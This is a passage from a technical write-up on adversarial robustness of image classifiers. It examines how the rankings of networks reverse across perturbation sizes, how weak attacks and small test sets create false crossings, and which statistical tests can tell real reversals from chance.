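| 8/255 | 92.2% | 84.7% | 79.6% | 0.0% | 37.6% | 41.9% |

In every row, the ranking of every pair of networks reverses between size zero and the tested size. The ordinary network loses its lead somewhere below 2/255, so it is easy to rule out for anyone who expects attacks of that size. Choosing between the mixed and adversarial networks is harder. When the tested size is 8/255, the mixed network is 5.2 percentage points ahead in clean accuracy and 4.4 points behind in robust accuracy. Their curves cross somewhere between zero and 8/255, but we can't determine from these measurements whether that happens at 1/255 or at 7/255.

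The robust error curves of undefended networks may also cross one another. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet classifiers and reports that the more accurate ones tend to have smaller adversarial distances, which we would expect if many of their curves cross.

This trade-off is not universal. Tsipras and colleagues found that on MNIST, adversarial training at ℓ∞ size 0.1 gave slightly higher clean accuracy than ordinary training (99.36% against 99.31%) and far higher robust accuracy at 0.1 (95.1% against 29.5%). The difference in clean accuracy is only five images in 10,000, but these results show no sign of a reversal. They also found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST.

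### Do real classes force a trade-off?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An unchanged input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other, so if an adversary moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others. The classifier therefore has 100% robust accuracy at every perturbation size below r, and no other classifier can do better at those sizes.

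Their measurements suggest that real images meet this condition at the perturbation sizes usually tested, except for a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet it, because its strong feature is sometimes wrong and its normally distributed features can take any value, so inputs from the two classes can be arbitrarily close together. Yang and colleagues add that the upper bound on robust accuracy applies only at sizes of at least 2η, the ℓ∞ distance between the class means in the weak features, whereas experiments on images use sizes much smaller than the gaps between classes.

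I find the first of these points persuasive against the claim that a trade-off is inevitable for images.

The second is weaker against the reversal, because the averaging classifier loses its lead at perturbation size 0.0136, which is less than half of η and far below 2η.

Separation also guarantees only that a good classifier exists, not that training will find it. The nearest-class rule requires the location of every possible member of each class, but a training set contains only a sample. Tsipras and colleagues had acknowledged that even if a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists for some benchmark, trained networks may depend on features that an adversary can easily manipulate.

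The networks that Yang and colleagues trained do show the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ size 0.031. The strongest setting of TRADES, a method that penalises a network when its output changes near a training image, gave 84.5% clean and 48.6% robust accuracy. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised these to 84.7% and 52.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to poor generalisation, because their robust networks did far better on training images than on test images. If they are right, better training could remove the reversal, but anyone comparing existing networks still has to account for it.

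### When the best classifier depends on the perturbation size

Dobriban and colleagues prove that, for two equally common Gaussian classes and ℓ2 perturbations, the most accurate classifier also has the lowest possible robust error at every perturbation size for which the task is still feasible. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, the best linear classifier can change with perturbation size even when the classes are equally common.

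Their Theorem 6.3 gives the exact form. Let the features be independent and normal with variance 1, and let feature i have mean μᵢ in the plus class and −μᵢ in the minus class. At ℓ∞ size ε, an optimal linear classifier gives feature i the weight

- μᵢ − ε if μᵢ ≥ ε;
- 0 if μᵢ lies between −ε and ε;
- μᵢ + ε if μᵢ ≤ −ε.

It predicts plus when the weighted sum is at least q/2, where q is again the logarithm of the ratio of the minus share to the plus share. A feature with a mean smaller than ε gets no weight because the adversary can subtract more from the score through that feature than the feature adds on average.

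The strong feature of the first example is now normally distributed with mean 2, and the 10,000 weak features still have mean 0.03. At perturbation size 0, the best classifier uses every feature, with weight 2 on the strong one and 0.03 on each weak one. At sizes of 0.03 and above, the best linear classifier uses only the strong feature.

| Perturbation size (ℓ∞) | 0 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, all features | 99.98% | 86.3% |
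| Robust accuracy, strong feature only | 97.7% | 97.6% |

The curves cross at a perturbation size of about 0.0194. Each classifier is the best linear one at one of the two sizes, so a poor choice of classifiers can't explain the reversal.

Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar cut-off when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while adversarial training at ℓ∞ size 0.2 gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. On the training images, clean accuracy was 98.4% with ordinary training and 94.1% with adversarial training. On the test images, robust accuracy at size 0.2 was 15.0% and 74.7%. (The printed clean test accuracy of the adversarially trained classifier, 70.05%, must be a mistake, since robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.)

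Features can also stop being useful when the adversary is limited in how many it may change, rather than how far it may change them. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) describes an attack that makes a chosen set of features useless if the limit is large enough. No classifier can then do better than the best one that ignores those features.

With three classes, the best classifier can change abruptly as ε grows. Suppose the classes lie on a line with means −2, 0 and 2, standard deviation 1, and shares of 35%, 30% and 35%. The most accurate classifier assigns the middle label between about −0.92 and 0.92. A larger ε lets the adversary push more middle inputs out of this interval and more outer inputs into it. If the interval is no wider than 2ε, the adversary can push every middle input out of it, so removing the interval is better.

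Dobriban and colleagues derive formulas for classifiers with two cut-off points, which show that the best classifier stops using the middle label at a perturbation size of about 0.35. Just below that size, its middle interval is still about 1.76 wide. The classifier without a middle label has a clean error of 31.6%, against 20.5% for the most accurate classifier. At size 0.5 it has the lower robust error, 34.7% against 39.9%, even though it misclassifies every member of the middle class.

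## Five training methods for image classifiers, ranked at three sizes

No formula gives the robust error of a trained image network, so a researcher has to attack two networks to find out whether their robust error curves cross. Risse and colleagues attacked five small CIFAR-10 classifiers that differ only in training method. Each has two convolutional layers, which scan the picture with 16 and 32 small filters, followed by a layer of 100 units and an output layer.

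- Ordinary training fits the network to unchanged images.
- Adversarial training fits it to batches in which half the images are unchanged and projected gradient descent has altered the other half.
- KW, which takes its name from Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, minimises a computable upper bound on the loss that any perturbation within a chosen size could cause.
- MMR + AT combines adversarial training with the maximum margin regulariser, a penalty on training images that lie too close to a decision boundary.
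- MMR-Universal applies this penalty to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances at the same time.

The first four networks come from *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018), and the fifth comes from *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019). Risse and colleagues found these robust errors by running projected gradient descent in ℓ∞ on the full test set.

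| Perturbation size (ℓ∞) | Ordinary | Adversarial | KW | MMR + AT | MMR-Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training has the lowest robust error at 1/255 and the highest of the four defended networks at 8/255. Four of the six pairs of defended networks change order as the perturbation size grows. Adversarial training has lower error than KW and MMR + AT at 1/255 but higher error at 4/255. It has lower error than MMR-Universal at 4/255 but higher error at 8/255. KW has higher error than MMR + AT at 1/255 but lower error at 4/255. MMR-Universal has higher error than both KW and MMR + AT at all three sizes.

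Two of the four reversals are clear. Adversarial training is 5 percentage points ahead of KW at 1/255 and 19 points behind at 8/255, and it goes from 4 points ahead of MMR + AT to 8 points behind. The other two reversals are less convincing because each depends on a one-point difference between rounded figures, so the measured gap could be anything from almost zero to two points.

The reversal between adversarial training and MMR-Universal also happens where neither network is useful. At 8/255, both do worse than a program that labels every picture "cat", which has a robust error of 90% at every perturbation size because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes.

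### The training size does not explain the table

Differences in training size, the perturbation size used in training, can't be the main reason the ranking changes here. Croce and colleagues generally trained at the size they meant to test, which was 2/255 for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, and adversarial training, KW and MMR + AT all appear to share that training size. Such differences do affect the ranking in later experiments, where each method pushes the decision boundaries out to about its training size, so networks with different training sizes lead in different ranges.

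Their own measurements add two points to each curve. The lower bounds on robust error at 2/255 come from attacks and the upper bounds from certificates, both on the first 1,000 test images.

| | Clean error | Robust error at 2/255, at least | Robust error at 2/255, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 27.0% | 52.5% | 88.5% |
| KW | 38.9% | 46.6% | 48.0% |
| MMR + AT | 35.4% | 47.9% | 54.2% |

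The network with ordinary training has a clean error of 24.6%. Adversarial training raises this by about 2 points, to 27%, and KW raises it by 14, to 39%. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the error reaches 92% for adversarial training and 73% for KW. Judging by the attacks, the two curves cross at about 1.5/255, so adversarial training already has a higher error than KW at the size it was meant to defend against.

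A weak attack cannot explain this crossing. At 2/255, KW's robust error is at most 48.0% and adversarial training's is at least 52.5%, but KW has the higher clean error. Unless the first 1,000 test images are very unrepresentative, the true curves must cross between zero and 2/255.

KW's flatter curve probably comes from its loss, an upper bound that overestimates the damage a perturbation can do. A network that keeps this bound low may stay robust to perturbations somewhat larger than its training size. The unchanged images in the adversarial training batches probably make that method's curve steeper, since Tsipras and colleagues found that mixing them in raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. The adversarial training result in the first table therefore comes from batches that were half unchanged images, and a network trained only on attacked images might have had a flatter curve.

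### Boundaries that stop just past the training size

Training size can still affect the shape of an individual curve, for example when a network is trained with the maximum margin regulariser. This regulariser works on networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible images into many regions and is linear within each one. For a correctly labelled image, let d_B be the distance to the edge of its region, and let d_D be the distance to the decision boundary the network would have if that region's linear function applied everywhere. Both distances have exact formulas. If d_D is no larger than d_B, then d_D is the minimum adversarial distance. Otherwise, d_B is a lower bound on that distance.

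Croce and colleagues add this penalty for each training image:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ).

(They allow a separate target γ for each term, but found that equal values worked best.) Once both distances reach γ, the penalty is zero and no longer affects the boundary.

Risse and colleagues plotted the ℓ∞ curves of MMR + AT networks for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. The training size was 0.1 for both, and both curves change slope at about that size. They suggest that this could be a sign of overfitting to the training size. If training moves the decision boundaries until they are just over 0.1 from most images, robust error at 0.1 is low, but the network isn't much harder to fool in general. Plotting the curve can reveal this overfitting.

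*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) makes the suggestion more credible. It reports the robust accuracy of MNIST networks trained adversarially at several ℓ∞ perturbation sizes.

| Training size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | at 0.2 | at 0.3 | at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 96.4% | 48.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.2 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 92.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 96.0% | 91.8% | 0.2% |
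| 0.4 | 96.6% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 86.5% | 77.5% |

The third network's robust accuracy drops from 91.8% at a perturbation size of 0.3 to 0.2% at 0.4. It is 5 points ahead of the fourth network at 0.3, one of the usual sizes for MNIST, and 77 points behind at 0.4. Another network, whose training size rose gradually to 0.45, kept 87.3% robust accuracy at 0.4, so the images do not make this drop unavoidable.

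The CIFAR-10 curves of Ding and colleagues have no such sharp drop. It would require many images with distances just above the training size, and most CIFAR-10 test images have smaller distances. A network trained at 8/255 has only 46.5% robust accuracy at that size.

### Networks that differ only in training size

Ding and colleagues used a much larger model for CIFAR-10, a 28-layer wide residual network. They attacked each network directly from ten random starting points and also tested it on the perturbations made for all the others, for a total of 320 attacks in ℓ∞. An image counted as safe only if every attack failed. The table gives robust accuracy for five networks that differ only in the perturbation size used in training, with the highest value in each column in bold.

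| Training size (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | at 8/255 | at 12/255 | at 16/255 | at 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | **90.4%** | 66.3% | 33.5% | 12.2% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| 8/255 | 85.1% | **67.7%** | 46.5% | 26.6% | 12.3% | 4.7% |
| 12/255 | 77.9% | 63.9% | **48.2%** | 32.1% | 18.7% | 9.5% |
| 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 33.6% | 22.7% | 13.4% |
| 20/255 | 61.1% | 51.7% | 43.1% | **33.7%** | **24.6%** | **15.7%** |

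All ten pairs change order. The network with the smaller training size always has the higher clean accuracy, and the one with the larger training size always has the higher robust accuracy at 20/255. The crossings fall in these ranges:

- below 4/255 for training sizes 4 and 8 (in units of 1/255);
- between 4/255 and 8/255 for 4 and 12, 4 and 16, 4 and 20, and 8 and 12;
- between 8/255 and 12/255 for the other five pairs, although 16 and 20 are only 0.09 points apart at 12/255.

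Nine of the ten reversals therefore happen between two nonzero perturbation sizes, where they are easier to miss. A benchmark at 8/255 would rank the network trained at 12/255 first, the one trained at 8/255 second and the one trained at 16/255 third, even though the network trained at 16/255 is 7 points ahead of the one trained at 8/255 when both are tested at 12/255.

At each tested size from 4/255 to 16/255, the best network had been trained at a larger size. For example, training at 12/255 works better than training at 8/255 when the test size is 8/255. Similarly, when Croce and colleagues tuned their regulariser, the best target γ was usually 1.5 to 2 times the size at which they measured robust error. This is probably because distances are shorter on new images than on training images, so training has to target a larger size than the one used for testing.

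For ℓ2, Ding and colleagues used training sizes of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. All ten pairs of networks again change order: one below size 0.5, five between 0.5 and 1, and four between 1 and 1.5. They also used a minimum-norm attack to estimate the minimum adversarial distances of 1,000 test images for these networks.

| Training size (ℓ2) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of distances | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
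| Median | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Upper quartile | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 | 2.10 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.19 |

A larger training size spreads the distances out. Images that were already fairly safe move further from the boundary, while the network misclassifies more of the difficult ones even without an attack. Two of the networks misclassify over a quarter of the unchanged images, so their lower-quartile distance is zero. Ranking by mean distance would put the network with training size 2.5 first, although it misclassifies about a third of the unchanged images.

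The same result holds for large photographs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness (Python Library)*, list ImageNet classifiers trained at ℓ∞ sizes of 4/255 and 8/255. The first has 62.4% clean accuracy and the second 47.9%. Their robust accuracies are 33.6% and 33.1% at 4/255, but 13.1% and 19.6% at 8/255. Their robust accuracy curves probably cross just above 4/255, so a benchmark at 4/255 would show almost a tie.

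All of these networks date from 2020 or earlier, and the one that Risse and colleagues tested is very small, so the exact perturbation sizes at which the rankings reverse are no guide to current defences. But the reversals also occur in the larger networks, so they are not limited to the small one.

Training can also fail outright if the perturbation size is too large. The two networks that Ding and colleagues trained at 28/255 and 32/255 had exactly 10.00% robust accuracy at every tested size, the same as a classifier that gives every picture the same label. These two networks had the highest robust accuracy of all the CIFAR-10 networks in the study at test sizes of 28/255 and 32/255.

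### A separate size for each image

Ding and colleagues object to training with the same perturbation size for every image, because some images are much harder to protect than others. They show that if the fixed size ε is below an image's minimum adversarial distance, a training step raises a lower bound on that distance. If ε is above it, the step raises only an upper bound, and the distance itself may shrink.

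Their alternative, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, tries to increase each distance directly. For images that the network gets right, the objective is to minimise

max(0, d_max − minimum adversarial distance),

where d_max is a cut-off chosen in advance. Images that the network gets wrong contribute an ordinary classification loss instead. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Projected gradient descent looks for a harmful direction, starting from the distance found for that image in the previous pass through the data.
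2. A search along that direction finds the point where the label flips, which approximates the smallest misclassifying change.
3. If this change is smaller than d_max, the network's weights move so as to reduce the loss at that point, which pushes the decision boundary away from the image.

In practice, they also include the loss on unchanged images, because without it the attack in the first step works less well.

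MMA training does help with difficult images. Ding and colleagues tracked the ℓ2 distance from each of 500 CIFAR-10 training images to the decision boundary. After training with a fixed perturbation size of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had a distance below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a d_max of 3.

MMA training still requires a choice of d_max, but the result depends on it much less than it depends on the perturbation size in fixed-size training. With d_max set to 12/255, 20/255 and 32/255 in ℓ∞, clean accuracy was 88.6%, 86.6% and 84.4%. When Ding and colleagues used the same three values as fixed training sizes, increasing the perturbation gradually to each size so that training would not fail, clean accuracy was 79.4%, 65.8% and 38.8%.

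The order of the three MMA networks still reverses between 4/255 and 8/255, however. At 4/255, their robust accuracies are 68.0%, 66.9% and 64.8%, and the network with the smallest cut-off is best. At 8/255, the same networks have 43.4%, 46.9% and 47.2%. The MMA network with the largest cut-off also changes places with TRADES, which has nearly the same clean accuracy (84.9%).

| Perturbation size (ℓ∞) | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
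|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, MMA with cut-off 32/255 | 64.8% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 18.9% | 10.2% |
| Robust accuracy, TRADES | 71.0% | 52.9% | 33.0% | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Robust accuracy, training size 12/255 | 63.9% | 48.2% | 32.1% | 18.7% | 9.5% |

TRADES is well ahead at small sizes and falls slightly behind between 12/255 and 16/255. The network trained at a fixed size of 12/255 is ahead of the MMA network at 8/255 and 12/255 but behind it at the other three sizes in the table and on clean accuracy, so their ranking reverses twice as size increases. Their robust accuracies differ by only about a point or less, though, and a second MMA network with a different random start scored 1.2 points lower at 8/255, so the two reversals may be an accident of one training run. The MMA network's lead in clean accuracy is 6.5 points, much larger than the difference between the two MMA runs.

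Ding and colleagues claim that MMA training gives higher robust accuracy on average over a range of perturbation sizes, but their results only partly support this. Averaged over the eight tested sizes from 4/255 to 32/255, the best MMA network has 22.5% robust accuracy, a network trained at a fixed size of 16/255 has 23.2%, and TRADES has 23.7%. If clean accuracy is included as a ninth value, the MMA network averages 29.4%, which is above the fixed-size network's 28.3% but below TRADES at 30.5%. The main advantage of MMA training over a fixed size is that it loses less clean accuracy for a similar robust curve, without a careful search for the right training size.

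### Customary sizes in two norms

Croce and Hein designed MMR-Universal to make a network robust in every ℓp norm at once by controlling only the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image keeps its label under any ℓ1 change of up to 1 and any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.01. For an arbitrary classifier, this guarantees the label only against ℓ2 changes of up to about 0.02. If the classifier is linear around the image, the label must also stay the same under any weighted average of those changes, which raises the guaranteed ℓ2 size to √(1 × 0.01) = 0.1. The method therefore pushes the edges of the linear regions, as well as the decision boundaries, away from the training images.

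In the comparison by Risse and colleagues, an MMR + AT network trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations had better robustness curves than MMR-Universal in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

Whether MMR-Universal or a second MMR + AT network, trained at ℓ2 size 0.1, ranks higher depends on the norm used to test them. MMR + AT has the lower robust error at the customary ℓ∞ size of 2/255, while MMR-Universal has the lower robust error at the customary ℓ2 size of 0.1. Risse and colleagues also report that the two are about equal at 3/255 in ℓ∞, and that MMR + AT is ahead in ℓ2 at the very small size of 3/255, or 0.012. So MMR + AT leads at small sizes in both norms. The order differs at the customary sizes at least partly because 2/255 is below the size where the curves meet in ℓ∞, while 0.1 is above the size where they cross in ℓ2.

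The results of Croce and colleagues show a larger change of this kind, between networks trained separately for each norm. At 2/255 in ℓ∞, the robust error measured by attacks was 52.5% for adversarial training, about 6 points worse than for KW. At 0.1 in ℓ2, it was 35.8%, about 8 points better than KW's 43.9%. The ℓ2 result is much less certain, because the certified upper bound on robust error was 100% for adversarial training and 49.0% for KW.

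## Apparent reversals caused by weak attacks or small test sets

Attacks alone could not settle whether adversarial training or KW is more robust in ℓ2, because an attack can miss an image. This happens when a misclassifying change exists within the perturbation size and the attack fails to find it. At every size, therefore,

measured robust error = true robust error − share of images that the attack misses.

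An attack can create or hide a crossing if it misses more images on one classifier than on the other. Missing 10% of the images on A and 2% on B, for example, overstates A's robust accuracy relative to B's by 8 points, while missing 5% on both leaves their order unchanged. An attack can miss several percent of the images even on a defended network. In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), a ResNet-50 had 48.7% robust accuracy against projected gradient descent with 5 steps, 43.7% with 10, 42.7% with 50 and 42.3% with 200. The 5-step attack therefore missed at least 6.4% of the images, and the 10-step attack at least 1.4%.

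### A ballot reader that seems to recover

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, attacked six classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. For each classifier they used 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that it labelled correctly, so its accuracy before the attack was 100%. They ran APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, at ℓ∞ perturbation sizes from 4/255 to 255/255.

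They ran the attack with two losses, cross-entropy (the usual training loss) and the difference between the classifier's two output scores. The table gives robust accuracy for four classifiers whose training data included many artificial borderline marks. SimpleCNN is a small convolutional network, and the SVM is a linear support vector machine.

| Classifier and attack loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
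|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, score difference | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| SimpleCNN, score difference | 100% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
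| SVM, either loss | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0% | 0% |

With cross-entropy, VGG-16 has 0% robust accuracy at 64/255 and 45.3% at 255/255. This rise means the attack failed at 255/255, since true robust accuracy cannot increase with perturbation size. At 255/255 the adversary can even replace a blank bubble with a filled one, so any classifier that tells the two apart must have a robust accuracy of zero.

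Mahmood and colleagues traced such failures to rounding. A network turns its output scores into probabilities, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the probability of the correct label approaches 1. For one borderline mark, ResNet-20's scores were 49.2 and −48.6, which makes the probability of the wrong label about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The computation rounded this to zero, so the gradient was zero and the attack had no direction to follow. On another ResNet-20, whose training data had no borderline marks, the gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 bubbles tested. The score difference avoids this problem because it does not use the probabilities.

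The cross-entropy attack produces a false reversal between VGG-16 and ResNet-20. VGG-16 is far ahead at 8/255 (100% against 30.4%) but behind at 16/255 (49.2% against 64.7%). When the attack uses the score difference instead, ResNet-20 has zero robust accuracy at every tested size, so it never overtakes VGG-16.

The cross-entropy attack also misses a crossing that appears under the better score-difference attack. SimpleCNN is ahead of the SVM at 4/255 and 8/255. At 32/255, the two are within one image of each other under the cross-entropy attack, but under the score-difference attack SimpleCNN falls to 0% while the SVM is at 49.9%. The SVM has only 91.7% clean accuracy on ordinary bubbles, so its robust accuracy over all of them would be somewhat lower, but still far above zero.

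### What the two checks can catch

Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that robust accuracy never rises with perturbation size and that it reaches zero at a very large size. The first check is enough to detect the failures for VGG-16 and ResNet-20 in the table. Only the second detects the failure for the ResNet-20 trained without borderline marks, because its robust accuracy under cross-entropy was 100% at every size, including 255/255.

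The mistake would have reversed the ranking of this ResNet-20 and CaiT, a vision transformer. At a perturbation size of 32/255, the ResNet-20 seems to lead by 100% to 99.1%, but with the score difference, CaiT leads by 99.1% to 92.1%.

A curve can pass both checks and still be wrong. Another transformer, Twins, had 24.3% robust accuracy at 4/255 under an attack using cross-entropy and 0% at every larger size, which looks normal. An attack using the score difference reduced its accuracy at 4/255 to 1.1%.

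A researcher can force a curve to be monotone by reusing each successful adversarial example at all larger perturbation sizes, but this doesn't make the attack stronger. The ResNet-20 in the table would then have at most 16.8% robust accuracy from 4/255 onwards. It could still score higher than VGG-16 at 32/255, where VGG-16 has 2.0%.

Cross-entropy is sometimes a stronger attack loss than the score difference. It left VGG-16 with slightly lower robust accuracy at 16/255 and 32/255, which is one reason to combine several attacks, as Scionis and colleagues do.

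### Ten attack steps or two hundred

A less visible problem is an attack that stops too soon. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of features. They kept each encoder fixed, trained a linear classifier on its features to recognise 100 ImageNet classes, and attacked each resulting model on the same 994 images. The "budget" in the title is the number of attack steps. The perturbation size stayed at 0.25 in ℓ2 throughout the main comparison.

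Increasing the attack from 10 steps to 200 reduced the share of correctly classified images that survived by at least 20 points for 17 of the 42 encoders. The share for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, fell from 60.1% to 8.4%. The share for DINO ViT-S/16, which has a similar design but learned its features without labels, fell by only 2.0 points.

The rank correlation between survival under the short attack and the later loss was −0.006. (A rank correlation is 1 when two quantities put the encoders in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and near 0 when there is no consistent relation.) An encoder's score under the short attack therefore gives no indication of how much of it the longer attack would remove. The two attacks' rankings may still be related, since this correlation doesn't compare them, but losses this uneven are bound to change some rankings. Any encoder that scored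 between 10.4% and 60.1% under the short attack and then lost 2 points would rank below ViT-B/16 with 10 steps and above it with 200.

The same weakness could produce false crossings on a curve. An attack misses nothing at size zero, and at a large enough size even a short attack should succeed on every input. A weak attack underestimates robust error most between these extremes, so an encoder that is worse at every size could appear better at moderate sizes and worse again at larger ones.

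The short attack also provides a better predictor of the later loss than its survival rate. Huang and colleagues measured the margin, the score of the correct label minus that of its closest rival, and compared how far ten steps and a single step reduced it. They divided the difference by the reduction that the gradient at the unchanged image predicts. The median of this ratio, which they call drift, had a rank correlation of +0.811 with the later loss, and +0.882 in a separate set of 11 encoders. Because the long attack took about 19 times as much computing time, a study might run it on only some encoders. Choosing the 11 of the original 42 with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones, while choosing the 11 with the highest survival would find five, about as many as a random choice.

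A 500-step attack reduced ViT-B/16's survival from about 8% at 200 steps to 5.9%, so 200 steps were not quite enough for this model either. But most of the 42 encoders had no adversarial training, and the problem may be much smaller for defended networks. Four encoders trained for robustness showed no drop in survival between 10 and 200 steps. However, their margins were very large relative to the perturbation of 0.25, so this is weak evidence about the larger perturbations at which they begin to fail.

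### Counting the images on which two classifiers differ

Even a perfect attack would leave sampling error, because the test images are only a sample of those the classifier could be given. For example, two of the ballot classifiers, VGG-16 and Twins, have robust accuracies of 98.4% and 97.9% at 4/255, and 13.7% and 82.8% at 8/255, when their training data contains only ordinary bubbles. Twins leads by 69.1 points at 8/255, but VGG-16 leads by only 0.5 points at 4/255, or five images in 1,000. If we treat the two sets of images as independent, the standard error of that smaller gap (the typical size of a chance error) is about 0.6 points. VGG-16's lead at 4/255 could easily be luck, and without it the ranking does not reverse between these two sizes.

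For independent samples of n images each, the standard error of the gap between robust errors p and q is

√( p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n ).

With 1,000 test images and both robust errors near 50%, the standard error of the gap between them is 2.2 points. A gap needs to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a 2-point gap would be very weak evidence that the classifiers differ.

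Testing both classifiers on the same images usually gives a much more precise comparison. The images that both classifiers lose, or both keep, cancel out of the gap. Suppose that of 1,000 images, 60 are lost only by A and 40 only by B. A's robust error is then 2 points higher, and the standard error of the gap is

√( 60 + 40 − (60 − 40)²/1000 ) / 1000 ≈ 1 point.

Here, McNemar's test calculates the probability that 100 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40. The exact value is 5.7%, so this gap is borderline. The test requires the result for each image, which a table of robust accuracies does not contain.

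A small test set can also be easier or harder than the full set. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) compares robust accuracy on 512 randomly chosen images with published figures for the whole test set. Most differences were below 1.5 points, but one ImageNet network's robust accuracy was 31.1% on the subset and 29.2% on the full set. The order of the methods did not change, which is more likely when every method is tested on the same 512 images.

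Comparing figures from different subsets is riskier. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports that one small CIFAR-10 subset gave accuracies about 2 points lower than either a 500-image subset or all 10,000 images. As a result, the paper's figures for an existing method were lower than those in that method's original paper.

A paired test cannot correct for a weak attack. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) attacked ImageNet classifiers at ℓ1 size 20, with and without a cap on the change to any single input value. The cap only restricts the adversary, so it cannot raise true robust error. Yet on a vision transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of the correctly classified images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255.

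In a test on a ResNet-50, the attack was run five times with a cap of 64/255 and five times without it, and the run with the highest loss was kept for each image. Of 700 images, the attack succeeded on 18 only with the cap and on four only without it. This 2-point difference is statistically significant (McNemar's test, p = 0.004), but true robust error cannot be higher with the cap, because all 18 changes found under it are also allowed without it. Counting them as uncapped successes raises the uncapped success rate from 92.4% to 95.0%. The gap was 4 points after one run, so the extra runs halved it, whereas extra images would only have measured the same attack error more precisely.

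### A band for the whole curve

Someone looking for a crossing examines many perturbation sizes, and each one is another opportunity for chance to put the wrong classifier ahead. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality deals with all sizes at once. It applies to any cumulative distribution, and so to the robustness curve. For n independent test images,

P( the measured and true curves differ by more than t at some size ) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

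Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n), or 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 images and 1.4 for 10,000. A band extending t above and below the measured curve contains the whole true curve with at least 95% probability, whatever its shape. The usual 95% interval at a single perturbation size extends about 3.1 points either way with 1,000 images and a robust error near 50%. The true curve is the one the same attack would produce on unlimited images, so the band does not account for attack error.

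Bands for two curves must be slightly wider to hold jointly with 95% probability: ±4.7 points for 1,000 images and ±1.5 for 10,000. A reversal is very unlikely to be a sampling accident if A leads by more than twice that amount at one perturbation size and B does at another. That requires leads of more than about 9.4 points with 1,000 images, or 3 points with 10,000. This standard is strict because it ignores the benefit of testing both classifiers on the same images.

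The reversal that Risse and colleagues found between adversarial training and KW on 10,000 test images easily passes. Their reversal between adversarial training and MMR + AT probably passes too, although its smaller lead of 4 points is close to the limit once rounding is taken into account. Their two reversals with one-point leads fail.

### Locating the crossing

A reversal can be certain while the size at which it happens is not. Near the crossing, the gap between the two curves is roughly a straight line through zero, so

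standard error of the crossing size ≈ standard error of the gap / change in the gap per unit of perturbation size.

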